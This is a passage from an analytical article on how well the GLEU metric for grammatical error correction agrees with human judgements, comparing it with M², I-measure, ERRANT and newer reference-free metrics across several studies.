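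### Agreement on single sentences

Chollampatt and Ng were also the first to check GEC metrics against human judgements of single sentences. Besides GLEU and M², they tested I-measure, which calculates how much more accurate a text is, token by token, than the uncorrected source. It is negative if the system made the text worse. The table gives both of their versions of Kendall's tau, with duplicate outputs removed. The version that includes human ties credits a metric for matching them.

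| Metric | Human ties left out (14,584 pairs) | Human ties included (20,516 pairs) | Human ties that the metric matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLEU | 0.321 | 0.237 | about 180 (3%) |
| I-measure | 0.293 | 0.242 | about 690 (12%) |
| M² | 0.266 | 0.348 | about 3,260 (55%) |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Multiplying tau by the number of pairs gives a metric's agreements minus its disagreements. For GLEU, this is about 4,680 without human ties and 4,860 with them, so GLEU matched about 180 of the 5,932 human ties.

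Ties reverse the order of the two metrics. M² gives zero to any output that contains none of the reference's edits, as it does for both the "makes" and "making" versions, so it often ties outputs that people also tie. GLEU almost always gives two different sentences different scores, so it almost never matches a human tie.

The second column rewards metrics for matching human ties, so it doesn't show that M² judges sentences better. A metric that gave every sentence the same score would match all 5,932 human ties and reach a tau of 0.289, higher than GLEU's. The column without human ties is more relevant to choosing the better of two corrections. In that column, GLEU orders about 66% of the pairs correctly, counting its own ties as half right. When duplicate outputs stay in the data, GLEU's tau of 0.388 is significantly higher than I-measure's 0.368 and M²'s 0.300, but without the duplicates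 GLEU is no longer significantly ahead of both.

Unusually, I-measure agreed with human judgement better on single sentences, where it did nearly as well as GLEU, than on whole systems, where its correlation was −0.250.

### Averaging sentence scores

I-measure's odd result suggests that pooling spoils useful sentence scores. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault had already noticed signs of this in *There's No Comparison* (2016). They scored twelve CoNLL-2014 systems with twenty references per sentence and compared pooled scores with the mean of the sentence scores. The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with the second set of human rankings.

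| Metric | Pooled | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| GLEU | 0.725 | 0.852 |
| I-measure | −0.055 | 0.769 |
| M² | 0.692 | 0.648 |

They recommended that GEC researchers switch to averaging. Their tentative explanation was that pooling overestimates a system's performance because it spreads correct edits over all sentences, including those where the system left every error in place.

Only I-measure's improvement was statistically significant. GLEU's gain of 0.127 is less than one standard error with twelve systems, so it could easily be chance. The code also still contained the reversed penalty, which pooling applies once, to the total length, while averaging applies it to every short sentence. Nobody has shown how much of the gain remains once the penalty is corrected.

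In *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) argued that metrics should rank systems by the same procedure as human evaluation. They used each metric's sentence scores only to decide which of two corrections was better, then ranked the systems with TrueSkill, an algorithm that estimates each system's ability from its wins and losses. They compared the results with human judgements of whole sentences from the SEEDA data set. The new procedure raised the Pearson correlation for ERRANT, an edit-based metric similar to M², from 0.545 to 0.763. For GLEU, the Pearson correlation fell slightly, from 0.886 to 0.863, and Spearman's correlation fell from 0.902 to 0.846.

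Goto and colleagues suggest that GLEU did not benefit because people do not judge sentences by their n-grams. But the judges did not count edits either, and ERRANT, which does, improved a great deal. Ranking systems by GLEU's scores on single sentences works no better than ranking them by its pooled score. The test counted wins and losses instead of averaging scores, so it does not refute the 2016 result, but it gives little reason to expect a large gain from abandoning pooling. In machine translation, the reliable estimate of the gain from averaging is also small.

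### More than a thousand ways to correct a sentence

The "quiz … makes" example scored badly because the reference happened to change the other word. Real output has the same problem. Napoles and colleagues quote a student who wrote "We may in actual fact communicating" and misspelled "account". Both references insert "be" directly before "communicating". One system put it after "may", which is also correct, but left the misspelling, and judges ranked its sentence first. Another system corrected the spelling but left out "be" and introduced a new error, "a fake accounts". GLEU scored its sentence higher, at 0.64 to 0.62.

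*Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) estimates how many valid corrections a sentence has. Choshen and Abend asked crowd workers to correct 52 sentences of at most fifteen words, making only necessary changes. They then estimated how many corrections nobody in the sample had written, using a statistical method developed to estimate the number of undiscovered gene variants.

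| Corrections that a worker would choose with a probability of | Average number per sentence | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| at least 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| at least 1% | 8.7 | 58% |
| at least 0.1% | 74 | 75% |
| any | 1,351 | 100% |

The total is an extrapolation, and some of the rare corrections are surely mistakes. But when three other people checked a sample, they accepted even the rarest corrections 78% of the time. A quarter of the corrections workers choose are ones that fewer than one worker in a thousand would write, and no realistic number of references can cover those.

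Choshen and Abend then imagined a perfect system, which chooses among a sentence's valid corrections as a random worker would. Even with twenty references, its output would match one exactly only about half the time. With the usual two references, its M² score would be 0.42. GLEU gives partial credit for shared n-grams, yet its GLEU score would be only about 2% higher. Two real systems equalled or beat the perfect system on both metrics.

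The systems managed this by changing little. In the human corrections, 36 sentences have six changed words, while no system changed six words in more than five sentences. Choshen and Abend use a simplified model, in which only an exact match with a reference earns credit, to show why a cautious system does well. Suppose a system is 70% sure that a phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of correcting it properly, but the references contain a given valid correction only 40% of the time. The probability of earning credit is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if the system changes the phrase and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if it leaves the phrase alone. The system should therefore do nothing, even though its correction would probably help the writer.

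A correlation study cannot easily detect this bias. If all the systems make few changes, the study contains no extensive corrections that the metric could wrongly score low. Choshen and Abend therefore built a test, MAEGE, that needs neither system output nor human rankings. They applied an annotator's edits to a sentence one after another. Each edit should improve the sentence, so the correct ranking of the versions is known in advance. They used eight corrections by other people as references.

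GLEU did well on whole corpora, where its Spearman correlation with the number of applied edits was 0.736. Among versions of the same sentence, its Kendall's tau was −0.028, no better than guessing, compared with 0.111 for BLEU and 0.213 for M². For 22 of 27 error types, applying a valid correction lowered the GLEU score on average. One of these types is a missing modal verb, as in "they not want to know", where inserting "may" is correct but the references often correct the sentence differently.

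MAEGE treats all errors as equally serious and contains only mistakes that people make. It also varies the source, so the candidate sometimes contains errors that the source does not. When Choshen and Abend always used the student's original sentence as the source, GLEU's tau was still only 0.003, compared with 0.321 against human judgements of real system output. The most likely reason for the gap is that real systems also damage sentences, which GLEU can often detect because damage breaks matches with every reference. MAEGE tests only whether one more valid correction raises the score.

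### Fluent rewrites

The CoNLL-2014 systems are now old. *JELV* (2025), which presents a model for judging whether single edits are valid, notes that later research questioned many conclusions from the second set of human rankings. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, collected new judgements for SEEDA. Three native speakers ranked corrections that modern neural systems, GPT-3.5 and people had made to the same essays. These judges agreed with each other more than the judges of the older set had, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.29.

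The standard comparison uses twelve sets of corrections that stay fairly close to the source. On these, GLEU's correlation with human judgement was 0.847 (Pearson) for whole systems and 0.351 (tau) for single sentences. GLEU ordered 67% of the sentence pairs correctly. M² ordered 51% correctly, partly because it produced many ties. Excluding ties, it still ordered only about 60% correctly.

Two further entries, one by GPT-3.5 and one by a person who aimed for fluency, rewrite sentences more freely, and the judges ranked them highest. When Kobayashi and colleagues added them, GLEU's correlation for systems fell to −0.039 and its tau for sentences to 0.227. A fluent rewrite changes words that the reference keeps, so it loses n-gram matches even where it improves the sentence. In translation, the outliers that inflated correlations were very weak systems, but here they are the best entries,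 and GLEU scores them too low.

Extra references helped more than they did in Bawden and colleagues' experiment on translation. Adding eleven references with minimal edits raised GLEU's tau from 0.227 to 0.327 with the rewrites included. This fits Choshen and Abend's estimates, since a dozen references cover many of the common corrections but miss most of the rare ones. A further three fluent references raised tau to 0.463, and Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that such references may be useful for GLEU. That figure is doubtful, because adding the uncorrected source to the comparison lowered it to 0.370. Adding the source raised tau with the usual references and with the eleven extra ones, because the source is easy to recognise as the worst version.

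Researchers still use GLEU, and *gec-metrics* (2025), a software library for scoring corrections, includes it. Two papers from 2026 tested it again on SEEDA. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, introduced SURE, a neural metric that scores a correction from the source alone, without a reference. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, trained another such metric, RM-EVAL. These are the published results for GLEU against judgements of whole sentences:

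| Study | Systems, close corrections (Pearson) | Systems, rewrites added (Pearson) | Sentences, close corrections (tau) | Sentences, rewrites added (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues | 0.847 | −0.039 | 0.351 | 0.227 |
| Goto and colleagues | 0.886 | 0.155 | – | – |
| Ryu and colleagues | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.325 | 0.260 |
| Wu and colleagues | – | – | – | 0.23 |

The system-level figures contradict each other. The rewrites sharply reduce a high correlation in the first two studies but raise a low one in the third. Ryu and colleagues report the same correlations as Goto and colleagues for the three metrics that need no reference, but quite different ones for ERRANT and every other reference-based metric that both studies tested. The two studies therefore probably used different references, and GLEU's system-level correlation can evidently depend heavily on which references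 are used. The sentence-level figures agree much better, and all of them are low.

The judges' inconsistency cannot be the main reason, because other metrics agree far better with the same judges. With the rewrites included, GLEU orders 61% to 63% of the sentence pairs correctly, while SURE orders 81% correctly and has a tau of 0.615. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 reached 83% and a tau of 0.63 when asked to evaluate the corrections, and RM-EVAL, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, reached 84% and 0.62. RM-EVAL had an advantage because Wu and colleagues trained it on other judgements from SEEDA. They divided the data by pairs, so corrections of the same sentence may have appeared in both training and testing. SURE did not have this advantage, because it learned from the preferences of three language models on other essays.

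Ryu and colleagues also grouped the pairs by kind of system. The percentages in this analysis are lower than in their main results, so only the differences between the metrics are informative.

| Pairs compared | GLEU | SURE |
|---|---|---|
| A rewriting system and a conventional one | 57.3% | 72.3% |
| Two rewriting systems | 41.9% | 58.3% |
| Two conventional systems | 54.4% | 61.0% |

GLEU trails by 15 or 16 percentage points when a rewrite is involved and by about 7 when both systems stay close to the source. It was already weak on single sentences before language models began to rewrite, and fluent rewriting makes this weakness much worse.
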